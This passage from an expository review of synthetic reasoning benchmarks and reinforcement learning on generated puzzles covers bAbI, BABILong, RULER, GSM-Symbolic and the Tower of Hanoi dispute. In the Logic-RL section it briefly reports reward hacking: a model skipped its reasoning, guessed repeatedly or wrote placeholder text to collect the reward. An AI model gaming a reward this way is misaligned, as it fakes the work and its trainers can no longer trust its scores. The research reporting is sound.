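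Liu and colleagues designed both benchmarks after they knew how the approaches ranked on SQuAD. They showed that a synthetic benchmark can agree with natural ones, but not that anyone could have identified such a benchmark in advance. All 20 approaches had originally been tested on SQuAD, and none was a network designed for bAbI.

### Mixed bAbI tasks agree better

Tamari and colleagues' mixtures, which combine events and sentence forms from different bAbI tasks, come closer to SQuAD without adding any vocabulary.

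| Test | r with SQuAD | τ with SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Seven original tasks, one at a time | −0.4 to 0.08 | −0.35 to 0.03 |
| Mixture of two tasks | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Mixture of seven tasks | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The last τ is just below Liu and colleagues' mark of 0.8 and slightly above the 0.77 between SQuAD and DROP. Tamari and colleagues conclude that testing new combinations of skills is a good principle for designing synthetic benchmarks.

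Part of the agreement comes from pretraining alone. Every pretrained approach beats every non-pretrained one on SQuAD, and these comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs. A benchmark that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered each group at random would have a τ of about 100/190, or 0.53. The mixture of two tasks does no better than that, but the mixture of seven has a τ of 0.78, which requires at least 69 of the 90 pairs within the groups to be in the same order as on SQuAD.

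It is less clear that new combinations are the reason. The seven-task mixture is also much harder than the original tasks, so scores spread out instead of clustering at 100 percent. Any test with a wide spread has a better chance of agreeing with another. The two-task mixture also requires new combinations, but BiDAF, RoBERTa and T5 all score above 97 percent on it, and its agreement is weak. A mixture as hard as the seven-task one but without new combinations would separate the two explanations.

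## Does practice on synthetic tasks improve answers to natural questions?

Transfer here means that training on generated problems makes a model better at natural ones. Similar rankings on two benchmarks don't show whether this happens. Since 2020, researchers have reported large gains from transfer in language models, along with some clear failures, and they disagree about what the models learn.

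### How a model practises on generated problems

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true because both halves would be false. A knave can't say anything true, so Zoey is the knave and Oliver is the knight.

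Training repeats four steps:

1. A program generates a puzzle and its answer. Two settings control the difficulty: the number of islanders (2 to 8) and the number of logical connectives in a statement (1 to 4).
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer, with markers around each part.
3. A checker gives the response a score. Correct layout earns 1 point and faulty layout −1. A fully correct answer earns 2 points, a partly wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2.
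4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

This is reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward. Xie and colleagues' first layout rules had loopholes. The model skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote "thinking process here" instead of thinking, so the researchers tightened the rules each time.

The alternative to reinforcement learning is fine-tuning on worked solutions, where the model learns to reproduce each solution word by word. This requires a program that can write solutions as well as answers. Reinforcement learning requires only the final answer, much like weak supervision in bAbI.

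In Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, the training algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, and each scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When the model answers correctly half the time, over 99 percent of groups of eight contain both right and wrong responses. When it answers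 correctly 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, only about 8 percent do. A difficulty setting is therefore important because it can keep questions from being too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

Researchers have since built large collections of task generators. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100, each with its own checker. *SynLogic* (2025) covers 35 kinds of logic task, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks beat a comparable open model by 6 points on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Many BBEH tasks are also artificial puzzles, so this gain is weak evidence about performance on natural text.

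### Number drills and formal deductions

Training on synthetic tasks to improve answers to natural questions predates the current wave of reinforcement learning. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) tried to improve BERT's performance on DROP, where many questions require arithmetic on numbers in a passage. They generated a million calculations, such as 3 + 4 + 11 = 18, and 2.5 million short passages with questions. One passage describes a commander recruiting 1,949 Polish families and a householder recruiting 1,996 Japanese families, and its question is how many more Japanese families there were. They trained the model on this synthetic data first, then on DROP.

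The drills raised the model's F1 score on DROP from 49.3 to 72.3. (F1 measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) Either kind of drill alone raised it to about 68. The model's score on SQuAD, which needs no arithmetic, stayed level with ordinary BERT's, but only because training also continued on BERT's original task of filling in missing words. Without that task, accuracy on SQuAD fell by three points.

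*Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) objects that the generated passages were too close to the test, because they covered DROP's two topics, American football and history, with a similar vocabulary and similar ranges of numbers. This objection doesn't dispute the gain, but it weakens the claim that the model had acquired a general skill. Geva and colleagues' own analysis also weakens that claim, since 43 of a sample of 100 remaining errors involved a skill that the synthetic tasks did not cover.

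In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) tried to make practice material more general by generating it from a small set of deduction rules that can be combined over several steps to derive all the others. Earlier collections used more or less arbitrary sets of rules. Models trained on the new collection generalised better than models trained on the earlier ones, but the researchers also identified aspects of reasoning that this practice did not improve.

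### Four studies with natural tests

The comparison below includes two more studies from 2026. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by sending queries to a search tool. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems and tested them on mathematics and science. All four studies used reinforcement learning on small models, mostly from Alibaba's openly released Qwen family.

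| Study | Models (parameters) | Generated questions | Natural tests | Main gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | One, 7 billion | Under 5,000 | Two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC | Accuracy up by 125% and 38% of its starting value | The model before training |
| Kabra and colleagues, reading | Four, 0.6 to 4 billion | 10,000 of each kind | Five reading tests that need several facts | F1 up by 56 to 131% of its starting value for the smallest model | Format training, worked solutions, natural questions |
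| Kabra and colleagues, search | Four, 3 to 7 billion | About 55,000 | Six search tests | Average F1 from 25.5 to 48.4 for the largest model | 55,000 natural questions |
| Wang and colleagues | One, 4 billion, with a check at 8 billion | About 100,000 | Eight mathematics and science tests | Average accuracy from 49.4 to 60.1 | Format rewards, random rewards, worked proofs |

The first row is the weakest evidence. A model that goes from solving 4 problems in 100 to solving 9 has also improved by 125 percent, and without a control group it's hard to say what caused the improvement.

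The reading study is closest to the subject of bAbI. One of the study's generators writes 25 short articles about invented people and asks, for example, "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The others produce arithmetic word problems, family-tree questions, and knights-and-knaves puzzles. All four kinds of practice improved scores on natural tests such as HotpotQA. Even arithmetic practice raised the smallest model's F1 on HotpotQA from 35.7 to 47.9. But when the researchers used 10,000 questions of either kind, natural questions improved scores more than generated ones, and scores on each test improved most with that test's own training questions.

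In the search study, practice on natural questions gave better results on the three older tests, with an average F1 of 56.7 against 52.2 for the smaller Qwen model. Generated questions worked better on average on the three newer tests for both Qwen models, but one of those tests replaces every real name with an invented one, so it isn't really a natural test. The best evidence for generated practice comes from FRAMES, a test built on Wikipedia articles from 2023. In one pair of runs, the smaller Qwen model scored 27.6 on it after generated practice and 21.3 after natural practice. For the Llama and Phi models, natural questions still gave better results on the newer tests, even though a couple of those models' runs on natural questions broke down about halfway and the researchers had to use earlier versions.

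Wang and colleagues gave the model a list of facts and rules with four candidate conclusions, only one of which followed, and varied how rich the logic was. Practice with plain "if-then" rules never raised the average on the natural tests above 52, whereas problems that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all" raised it to 60.1. Part of the difference is that the richer problems took longer to learn. The kind of problem mattered too, since after about 100 training steps on each, the gain was 2.3 points with the if-then rules and 6.3 with the richer problems.

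*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a larger jump. After a 7-billion-parameter model had practised only on puzzles, its score on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from 16 to 36 percent. The score, pass@32, counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, much like the best-of-ten reporting in the bAbI papers. Under this rule, raising the chance of success per attempt from 1 to 2 percent raises the chance of solving a problem from 28 to 48 percent, so a small improvement in single attempts can account for a gain of 20 points.

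### Learning the answer format

A model can write the correct answer in the wrong place and score zero. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained the same four models with a reward for using the answer markers, whether or not the answer was correct. The figures are F1 scores on HotpotQA.

| Model | Before | After format training only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 59 | 64 |
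| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 48 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2 | 43 |

Format training alone raised the last model from near-total failure to a respectable score. In a study of only this model without that control, the whole gain would have looked like an improvement in reasoning.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that in the other three models, which already used the markers, the entire gain from generated practice came from learning to combine facts. That is convincing for the smallest Qwen3 model but too strong for the larger one. The larger model's HotpotQA score rose from 59 to 67 after arithmetic practice, and format training produced five of those eight points, though the split is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. The control also misses some effects of format, since rewarding an exact match teaches a model to give a bare name instead of a sentence,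 which raises F1 on natural tests without improving its reasoning.

Kabra and colleagues found some evidence that the models' reasoning improved as well. Two of the natural tests include answers to the intermediate steps, and more of those answers appeared in the models' written reasoning as practice went on. Neither the answer markers nor a shorter final answer would explain this increase.

Wang and colleagues used more controls. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same problems, for the same number of steps or on the same number of training examples, and changed only the method.

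| Training | Generated logic test (%) | Average of eight natural tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for right answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for correct format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning on worked proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

Only rewards for right answers improved the natural scores, so neither exposure to the problems nor practice with the format explains the gain.

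Fine-tuning on worked proofs halved the average score on the natural tests. The harm was milder in the reading study, where fine-tuning on worked arithmetic solutions raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 14 to 77 percent on arithmetic but lowered it from 59 to 58 on HotpotQA. Geva and colleagues' drills were also a kind of fine-tuning, and they helped, but they included ordinary language practice to prevent forgetting, and the model trained on DROP afterwards.

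### Longer answers

Practice on puzzles also makes models write longer responses. The responses of Xie and colleagues' model went from about 500 tokens to about 2,000. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average rose from 1,700 tokens to 5,600 when the reward depended on right answers, which was the only method that improved scores on natural questions. The average fell to 1,200 with random rewards and 900 with format rewards.

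A model might therefore do better at competition mathematics because it has learned to write longer answers, without getting any better at logic. Wang and colleagues' controls can't rule this out, because answer length changed along with the reward. A direct test would limit every model to the same number of tokens during training and testing, or reward length alone and see whether scores on natural questions rise.

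But the two explanations overlap, since working through each candidate conclusion makes a response longer. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the steps in correct responses to the logic problems. After reinforcement learning, the model made about 50 statements per response, and 95 percent of them followed from the given facts. The fine-tuned model made fewer than seven, and 98 percent followed. The extra length was therefore mostly valid steps. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer the generated problems briefly and accurately, and that brevity may partly explain why it performed so much worse elsewhere.

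Xie and colleagues warn that longer responses don't guarantee better reasoning. The search study gives clearer evidence of useful effort. With practice, the Qwen models learned to send queries roughly in proportion to the number of steps a question needed. Llama's queries levelled off on the harder questions and Phi's did not follow difficulty at all, but both models still improved.

### Skills that pretraining had already supplied

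Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses the model already sometimes produces, so a gain may mean that practice brought out an ability acquired in pretraining. As evidence, the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when trained with random rewards, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers.

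The review lists three competing explanations. The first is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. The third is that the starting model is strong enough to improve under almost any training. Random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or harmed them, and most of the gain vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. The studies differ in their models and prompts, so the review leaves the question open.

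*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises a simpler possibility, that the starting score was too low. The chat format used for testing sharply reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, so some of the later gain may have only restored that lost accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to measure how much a model can already do without being told which answers are right.

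When Wang and colleagues trained with random rewards, the average on natural tests fell by 1.3 points, so random rewards do not explain their gains. They used a newer Qwen model, and their finding is a good reason to run this control in each study instead of assuming its result from another.

Practising in fictional worlds also helps address the worry that practice merely teaches a model to use facts it has memorised. SynthWorlds has two versions of the same questions, one with real names and one with invented names. Before training, the smaller Qwen model in the search study scored about 8 points higher on the real version, presumably because it knew some of the answers. Practice on natural questions widened the gap to 11 points. Practice in fictional worlds closed it, and the model came to rely on the documents it found.

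The Qwen3 and Phi models in the reading study had already trained on synthetic reasoning problems before the researchers got them, so the experiments measure the effect of extra practice and don't show that practice created the skill of combining facts.

### Failures and mixed results

Practice on generated questions can teach a model the wrong habit. In the search study, Kabra and colleagues tried adding details to the questions, such as a person's date of birth or occupation. A rare detail identifies the right article almost by itself, so the model learned to paste the whole question into the search tool. It then did the same with natural questions, which seldom contain such rare details.

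One natural question was which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model with this habit sent six nearly identical queries and gave the wrong song. A model that had practised without the extra details identified the performer as Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and answered "Hey Jude". The shortcut did more harm here than the ones in bAbI, because training rewarded it until it became the model's normal way of searching.

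Other failures come from a mismatch between the practice and the test. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that puzzle practice often improves a model's mathematics. But one model's score on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, fell from 24.35 to 2.47 after it trained on other puzzles. The same study links weaker results on coding tasks to the fixed answer format of the puzzles.

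Results for bigger models are less consistent. When Kabra and colleagues extended the reading study to models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, some combinations of practice and test showed no clear gain. The training may have been the cause, since they used one seed each and, because memory was limited, fewer responses per question. Wang and colleagues' success at 4 and 8 billion parameters suggests that size alone doesn't prevent gains. These studies don't show whether the much larger commercial models would improve.

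Two studies of how models find information in long texts got opposite results on MDQA, a test in which a model answers questions from a collection of documents. *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to look up values in long lists of made-up keys, and it did better on MDQA than the same model trained on MDQA questions. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), Llama 3 trained on the best synthetic data scored 33 percent lower on MDQA than Llama 3 trained on real data, but only 2 to 4 percent lower on two other tests. More realistic synthetic data sometimes did worse than plainly artificial data. The studies used different models and different generated material, and the second concludes that nobody can predict the benefit from how a dataset is built.

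### Good practice and good measurement

If practice on synthetic problems improves a model's answers to natural questions, the two tasks share something that training can improve. Scores on the synthetic problems may still not measure how well a model answers natural questions. For example, practice on arithmetic word problems made a small model better at HotpotQA, but an arithmetic test is a poor measure of reading.

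Training on Wang and colleagues' generated logic problems could improve a model's answers to natural questions, but its score on those problems was a poor guide to how well it answered natural ones. The model fine-tuned on worked proofs got 97.3 percent of the generated test right, which would pass under bAbI's 95 percent rule. The model trained with rewards for right answers got 90.3 percent, which would fail, yet its average on the natural tests was more than twice as high. Of the five models, the one trained on proofs scored highest on the generated problems and worst on everything else. Validating the generated test would take scores from many systems on both kinds of question, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of rankings.

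A poor measure can also be good practice. A bAbI task that nearly every system solves is no use for ranking them, but each system may have learned something useful from training on it. Similarly, bAbI's narrow vocabulary helped make it a poor guide to natural text, but training on an invented world with a few sentence patterns still helped the search models learn to break a question into steps.

Practice also changes what a later score on the same kind of problem means. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97 percent on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science stayed at roughly 30 percent. The researchers suspect that logic problems are rare in pretraining text. If they are right, a score may show only how much practice a model has had with that kind of problem.

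## What do synthetic tasks and pass marks show about large language models?

The networks in the early bAbI papers learned each task from its own training questions. Researchers usually test a large language model without this training. They give it a text prompt containing instructions, perhaps a few solved examples, and then the story and the question. The size of a task's training set no longer affects the score, but the score does depend on the model's skill, its pretraining data and the wording of the prompt.

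Yang and colleagues compared two prompts when they tested GPT-3 on bAbI without their logic program. One prompt contained a few solved questions. The other also included the facts that lead to each answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The figures are accuracies in percent, except in the last row.

| Task | Solved questions | Solved questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2, two supporting facts | 60.8 | 72.2 |
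| 7, counting | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 11, basic coreference | 93.6 | 99.2 |
| 15, basic deduction | 57.0 | 95.0 |
| 16, basic induction | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| 19, path finding | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Average, all 20 tasks | 80.3 | 86.2 |
| Failed tasks | 14 | 10 |

Changing the prompt turned four failures into passes, and the score on basic deduction rose from very low to exactly 95 percent. Even with the better prompt, GPT-3 had a lower average score and failed more tasks than the small Query-Reduction Network trained on 1,000 questions per task.

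More examples can also lower a score. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) reports that the same version of GPT-3 scored 67 percent on basic induction with no solved examples, 50 with one and 37 with three, while its score on basic deduction rose from 61 to 68. Yang and colleagues got 90.8 percent from the same model on basic induction with a few examples. That is a large gap, though the two studies may have marked answers differently.

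### Hiding bAbI stories in books

By 2024, some models accepted hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. A common test was to insert one odd sentence into a long text and ask the model to retrieve it, and new models often did this perfectly. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by hiding bAbI stories instead. It scatters a story's sentences among sentences from old books, keeping the book sentences in their original order, and adds book text until the whole reaches a chosen length. The released versions run from the story alone to 10 million tokens. The 128,000-token version has about 89,000 words, the length of a novel.

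Kuratov and colleagues call accuracy above 85 percent satisfactory and accuracy below 30 percent a complete failure. They qualify this definition in a footnote, as the bAbI paper does, writing that it "is not universal and should be adapted to the specific task at hand". Their first results, now of historical interest, covered 34 models on the tasks with one, two and three supporting facts.

| Facts needed | Median accuracy without book text | Models above 85 percent with book text |
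|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | Most up to about 4,000 tokens; GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 (70B) up to 16,000; Qwen 2.5 (70B) and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000 |
| Two | 64% | None (only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro without it) |
| Three | 38% | None (the best scored below 80 percent) |

In the middle column, half the models scored 64 percent or less on questions that need two supporting facts, without the book text. Length can't explain those failures. The results show a problem with length only when a model passes without the book text and fails with it.

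Whether a model passes also depends on how the test is run and scored. For texts above 32,000 tokens, Kuratov and colleagues used 100 questions per task, so a model with a true accuracy of 85 percent would typically score between about 78 and 92 percent. Because of its safety filters, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused up to 14 percent of the longest requests, and the researchers left refusals out of their main chart. A model that refuses 14 percent of the questions and answers 95 percent of the rest correctly gets a satisfactory 95 percent if refusals are left out, but an unsatisfactory 82 percent if they count as wrong answers.

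Scores also depend on the scoring program. According to *Voltic* (2026), the official scorer looks for the correct answer only in the text before the first full stop, so a model that reasons in its first sentence and answers in its second gets no credit.

Kuratov and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a search program gives the model only the passages it picks out. Retrieval answered about 60 percent of one-fact questions correctly, however long the text was, but did worse than guessing on questions that needed two or three facts. For "Where is the milk?", the search finds "Mary got the milk there" but misses "Mary travelled to the hallway", which doesn't mention milk. The end-to-end memory network dealt with this problem by using extra hops.

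### BABILong in 2026

Results are very different when models are trained on the task. Kuratov and colleagues trained small models, with about 130 million parameters, on 10,000 examples per task, as in bAbI's 10k setting. These models kept high accuracy on texts of millions of tokens, up to 50 million for one design on one-fact questions. The researchers acknowledge that bAbI's few names and objects make this easier, because a trained model can learn which words mark a fact and ignore the rest.

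Recent progress at extreme lengths comes from models trained on the task. *ATLAS* (2025) reports more than 80 percent at 10 million tokens, which may still be below the 85 percent pass mark. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) reports that Hope, a small model designed to condense what it has read, stays stable up to 10 million tokens, while two earlier designs decline sharply beyond 1 million. All the small models, including Hope, did much worse without training on the task. The large models in that comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, are long out of date, so their failures beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens don't show what today's models can do from a prompt.

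Stanford AIMS Lab's database of test results marks the BABILong benchmark as saturated, but engineers still use it as a check. *Millie 2* (2026), which is about running a 177-billion-parameter model on phones, describes an adapted version with 64 questions, contexts of about 990,000 tokens, and supporting facts at least 500,000 tokens before the questions.

### A bar set by another model

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on long texts with 13 synthetic tasks, which include finding inserted numbers, following chains of assignments such as X2 = X1, picking out the most frequent words, and answering questions when most of the paragraphs are irrelevant. Its pass mark is 85.6 percent, the average score of a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on these tasks at 4,000 tokens. *RULER* defines a model's effective length as the longest text on which it still scores above that mark.

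The last column below applies bAbI's 95 percent mark to the same published scores.

| Model | Claimed length (tokens) | Longest length above 85.6% | Longest length at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | Over 128,000 | 64,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 |
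| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | 64,000 | Below 4,000 |

GLM4 handles texts twice as long as Qwen2 does under the lower pass mark, but fails even at the shortest length under the higher one. Its scores start at 94.7 percent and decline slowly, while Qwen2's start at 96.9 percent and then drop steeply. Lowering the pass mark from 85.6 to just 84 percent would change the effective length of five of the 17 models.

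When a pass mark is taken from another model, passing at least has a concrete meaning, that the tested model does as well as the other did on short texts, but this does not show whether 85.6 percent is enough for any purpose. Hsieh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not verify whether their tasks predict performance on realistic long documents, and they recommend the tasks only as convenient checks.

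By 2026, tests often measured more than the model alone. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) studied harnesses, which are programs that run a model, give it tools and divide up its work. On Oolong-Synthetic, a test with generated texts of up to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 71.75 percent in OpenAI's Codex harness and 81.36 percent in one that lets the model write scripts to start helper agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.77 percent in the second harness. With a pass mark of 80 percent, GPT-5 would therefore pass only in the second harness.

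### Changing the numbers in a word problem

GSM8K is a widely used set of school mathematics problems written by people. Its 1,319 test questions never change, so a model may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new tests of 100 questions that need the same steps as the originals.

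They also made harder versions. One adds two clauses that the solver has to use, such as a second price change and a discount. Another adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

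| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two more clauses (%) | Irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Their weakest evidence is from new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was higher than the typical new one, and their statistical test found most of these differences significant. But the test treats the original score as exact, and Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that this score is an estimate from 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88 percent has a standard error of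 about 3.2 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

They also stressed how much scores varied across the 50 tests. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard deviation was 3.4 points. If the model had the same 82.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the spread is no larger than expected. But a model that always solved some templates and always failed others would get the same score every time, so Phi-3.5-mini evidently solves some problems with one set of numbers and fails them with another. Occasional slips could cause this as easily as pattern matching.

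These objections don't affect the last two columns, where the drops are far too large to be luck. But some of the irrelevant clauses can be misread. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might wonder why the question mentions it. The kiwi problem doesn't have this ambiguity.

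The results differ greatly with the strength of the model. GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point when the numbers in the questions were changed, so by 2024 this change barely affected the strongest models. When two clauses were added, o1-preview lost two points and Phi-3.5-mini lost 43. Irrelevant clauses still lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, but that model is two years old, and the figure should not be assumed to apply to the models of 2026.

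### Contamination and familiar templates

Contamination means that the text a model trained on included test questions, or close copies of them, so the model can give the right answer from memory. The AIME mathematics competition, which has new problems each year, provides a hint of this. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noted that people scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower. The 2025 problems were probably no harder, but models had had less chance to see them.

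Kuratov and colleagues call generated benchmarks "immune" to contamination, which is true only of newly generated stories, whose answers no model can have memorised. Anyone can download the released files and train on them, and bAbI's own stories have been public since 2015. Even a new bAbI story has much in common with the old ones. Mary still picks up the milk and walks to the hallway, and the question is still where the milk is.

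| Change to the test | What stops helping | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| New random stories or numbers | Remembered answers | Familiar names, sentences and solution steps |
| New names and objects as well | Familiar vocabulary | Familiar sentences and solution steps |
| New combinations of rules | Solution steps learned for one template | Experience with similar problems |

GSM-Symbolic makes the first change and part of the second. A model that has learned from GSM8K how to solve a phone-bill problem can apply the same steps to any phone bill the template produces. *Millie 2* renames the characters in its bAbI stories, and the shuffled-word version of bAbI makes every word unfamiliar. Tamari and colleagues' mixtures of bAbI tasks make the third change.

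A high score on new problems built from a familiar template shows that the model can solve problems of that kind, but only a new template can test whether the skill extends further. Familiarity with a template isn't cheating, since people also learn by practising types of problem.

### The 2025 dispute over puzzles

Puzzles seem to avoid many of these problems, because a program can check every move and make the puzzle harder one step at a time. Shojaee and colleagues used four. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

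M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles of different sizes to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, and a single illegal move made an answer wrong. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at about eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help, and the models wrote less working as puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that the models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

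All-or-nothing marking can produce such a collapse by itself, as with the pass marks and apparent jumps discussed earlier. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5 percent of the time, however large the puzzle, would solve five disks 86 percent of the time, seven disks 53 percent, eight disks 28 percent and ten disks less than 1 percent. This doesn't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

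Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days with three objections, which hold up to different degrees.

The strongest objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every failure to solve it as a reasoning failure. Their results for those sizes therefore don't show how well the models reason. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

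Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. He pointed out that models sometimes stop listing moves on purpose, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At his estimate of about 10 tokens per move, eight disks would need about 2,600 tokens and twelve about 41,000, both within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argued that models misjudge how much they can write.

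Later work makes it unlikely that early stopping explains most failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the single-answer Tower of Hanoi test and found that no answers broke off early. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the original failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences. In an example of rule-breaking from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B played seven disks correctly for 22 moves, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3, made more illegal moves, and reported the puzzle finished after move 63. Solving it takes 127 moves with seven disks and 63 with six.

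Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a firm result, and the models may have recalled the program, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. Still, the experiment shows that a model can give a correct method and fail to carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. Whether that is a reasoning failure depends on whether the task is to find a method or to execute one.

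*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again reports a sharp collapse in performance as solutions get longer. GPT-5 Pro accepts 400,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Pro about a million, so running out of context is an unlikely cause. *LEAD* (2026) compares answering in one go with working in stages, where the model does as many steps as it can and then starts afresh from the current position. This helps separate the ability to choose a correct move from the ability to keep track of a long history.

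*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a language-model system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. That is far beyond the reported point of collapse, so the collapse is a limit on models answering in one pass, but not on every system built from them.

### Errors in the answer key

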